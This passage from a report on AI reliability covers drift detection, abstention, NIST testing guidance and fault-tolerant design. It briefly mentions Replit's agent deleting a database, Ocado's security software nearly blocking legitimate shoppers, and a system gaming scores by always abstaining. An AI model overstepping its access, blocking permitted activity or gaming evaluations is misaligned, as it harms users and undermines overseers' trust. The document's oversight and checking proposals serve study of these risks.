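The formula also assumes that orders are independent. Paydays, weekends and storms change thousands of orders at once, so the test will go off more often than the intended 5%. Pan and colleagues raise this problem in streaming data. One approach they describe is to develop and calibrate a score first, then run a test that accumulates evidence over time. They advise choosing the test by weighing the harm from false alarms against the harm from noticing late. A simple version for a grocer is to measure how much D varies between ordinary Saturdays and set the limit from that.

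An alarm can correctly detect a change in the data and still lead to the wrong action. In March 2020, the British online grocer Ocado had four times as many visitors as at any earlier peak. Kahn reports that its security software, which uses machine learning to spot unusual behaviour, misclassified the surge as a cyberattack and moved to block it. The software could not distinguish shoppers from attackers. Staff intervened before it shut out customers.

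Drift tests also miss changes that don't affect the inputs, such as the redrawn depot districts in the parcel example. For Instacart, a test on orders would have detected drift in March 2020, though probably no sooner than the reports of empty shelves. A drift test would have been more useful to a bank with the same customers, because the bank might wait a year to learn who defaults.

### Abstention

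A system can also decline the cases it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and passes the 200 cases it is least confident about to people. If those 200 contain 80 of the errors, the system is right on 97.5% of the other 800. If its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 contain about 20 errors, as any random 200 would, and accuracy on the other 800 stays at about 90%.

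Choosing which cases to pass on requires discrimination, meaning that confidence scores tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Calibration alone doesn't help. In this example, a system that reports 90% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its scores to choose between cases. The table assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

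| Discrimination | Errors among the 200 passed on | Accuracy on the other 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20 | 90.0% |
| 0.54 | 24 | 90.5% |
| 0.72 | 45 | 93.1% |
| 0.92 | 80 | 97.5% |

The most accurate agent in the Princeton experiment scored 0.54, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on the airline tasks. Under these assumptions, current agents' stated confidence would give much less than the 97.5% in the example.

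The people who take over must also do better than the system would have. In the good case, where confidence is informative, the system was right on 120 of the 200 cases it passed on, or 60%. If people get 90% of them right, there are 40 errors in total and overall accuracy is 96%. If they get only 60% right, because the cases are hard for everyone, overall accuracy is 90% and the company has paid for 200 reviews without gaining anything. When confidence is uninformative, people must get more than 90% right before the reviews reduce errors.

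Pan and colleagues argue that testers should count abstaining as reliable behaviour when a system detects that its reasoning is unsupported. That seems right, but a system could then earn a perfect score by always abstaining, so testers should report both how often it abstains and how often it is right.

Davis's experiment with the answer "I don't know" suggests that abstention would have helped GPT-3, though it also made the model miss many easy questions. PULSE could have run its search from ten starting points and declined to return a face when the results disagreed. But if every search had led to a white face, the agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Instacart's model kept giving high probabilities of being in stock to goods that had run out, because its confidence came from the same outdated records as its forecasts. Abstention tends to fail this way when the world changes suddenly,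 so it then also needs a drift test or an outcome monitor.

### Official guidance on testing

NIST's recent documents help organisations design tests but don't specify what result is good enough. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), an initial draft open for comment until 6 October 2026, is the most general of them. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. In the framework's four stages, an organisation states what it wants to learn, builds tests for its own setting, runs them, and questions the evidence. This approach would have served Nabla better than OpenAI's benchmark scores because it starts from the intended use.

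In an outline for a proposed general standard on AI testing, NIST said it did not expect to recommend specific methods, because the field is changing too fast. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a narrower draft about running automated benchmarks on language models and agents.

Guidance on monitoring is even less settled. Rao and colleagues report that people at NIST's workshops complained of having no standards to monitor against and often not knowing what to measure. Some also asked how to set a baseline and how far a system can stray from it before someone should act. The FAA gives aircraft makers a number for each severity of failure, but a company that follows NIST's drafts still has to choose its own numbers.

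### Test more, update continuously, or tolerate errors

With a limited budget, a developer has to decide where to put most of the effort.

**More testing before release** suits tasks where conditions stay stable and errors are hard to undo, such as reading scans from a known type of camera. Medical AI could be tested much more than it is. HealthDay (2026) reports a study that found only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. But testing can't cover events that nobody imagines, and the results lose value when the system or its surroundings change. No realistic amount of extra testing in 2019 would have kept Instacart's forecasts accurate in March 2020.

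**Continuous updating** suits tasks like Instacart's, where new data arrive steadily and no single decision carries high stakes. CSET's examples are web search, speech recognition and translation, where being slightly out of date does little damage. Using this approach means tolerating some errors while the system learns, so it doesn't suit a task where the first error may kill someone.

Updating a model also requires feedback to arrive faster than the world changes. If a model needs ten days to catch up and conditions change once a year, it is out of date about 3% of the time. If they change every two weeks, it is out of date about 70% of the time. Early in the pandemic, Hollister similarly argued in *Here's how to check in on your AI system* that gradual updating isn't enough after a large change, and that rebuilding an inventory model may not be worth the cost if shopping is about to change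 again. Schuren pointed out that people who had stockpiled toilet paper might buy none for months, while a model trained on the panic buying would predict more of it.

Opponents can also exploit the delay. CSET expects machine learning to struggle most where someone gains by fooling it. If a poacher evades the rangers' software for a while, the rangers may still catch him, but even a brief failure in a military system can be catastrophic.

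**Designing the surrounding system to tolerate errors** works when something outside the model can stop a mistake or reverse it. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. US shares lost $136 billion in value and recovered three minutes later. The full story is unknown, but CSET suspects the drop was caused by programs that rated the tweet as reliable and apparently did not account for the lack of reports from other reliable sources. A rule requiring a second source before trading would have stopped the programs from trading on the tweet alone, even if they rated it as reliable.

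For AI agents, Pan and colleagues recommend explaining the job as carefully as one would to a junior employee, but giving the agent no more access than an untrusted account. A separate program that the agent can't alter checks each action before it takes effect. It can log minor risks, refer larger ones to a person and block the worst. Such a check could have stopped Replit's agent from deleting the database. Schuren also suggested keeping a less efficient but sturdier model to fall back on when conditions become abnormal.

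Tolerating faults also has drawbacks. Checks slow the work down, reviewers miss errors, and a safeguard that blocks good actions can be as harmful as the fault, as nearly happened at Ocado. Tolerance is the best choice for drafting, coding and office work, where people can reject or undo most mistakes. It works badly where an action is final or nobody can recognise a mistake.

Instacart could update its forecasts and also tolerate their errors by letting shoppers offer a replacement when an item is missing. GPT-3 could at most have drafted medical answers for a doctor who had time to check them, and only after much more testing than it got. Testing, updating and tolerating errors would still not make PULSE fit to identify a stranger. More testing would only confirm that it invents faces, updating needs feedback that is rarely available, and a detective who sees the wrong face has nothing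 to check it against. The remaining safeguard is to keep its pictures out of investigations.
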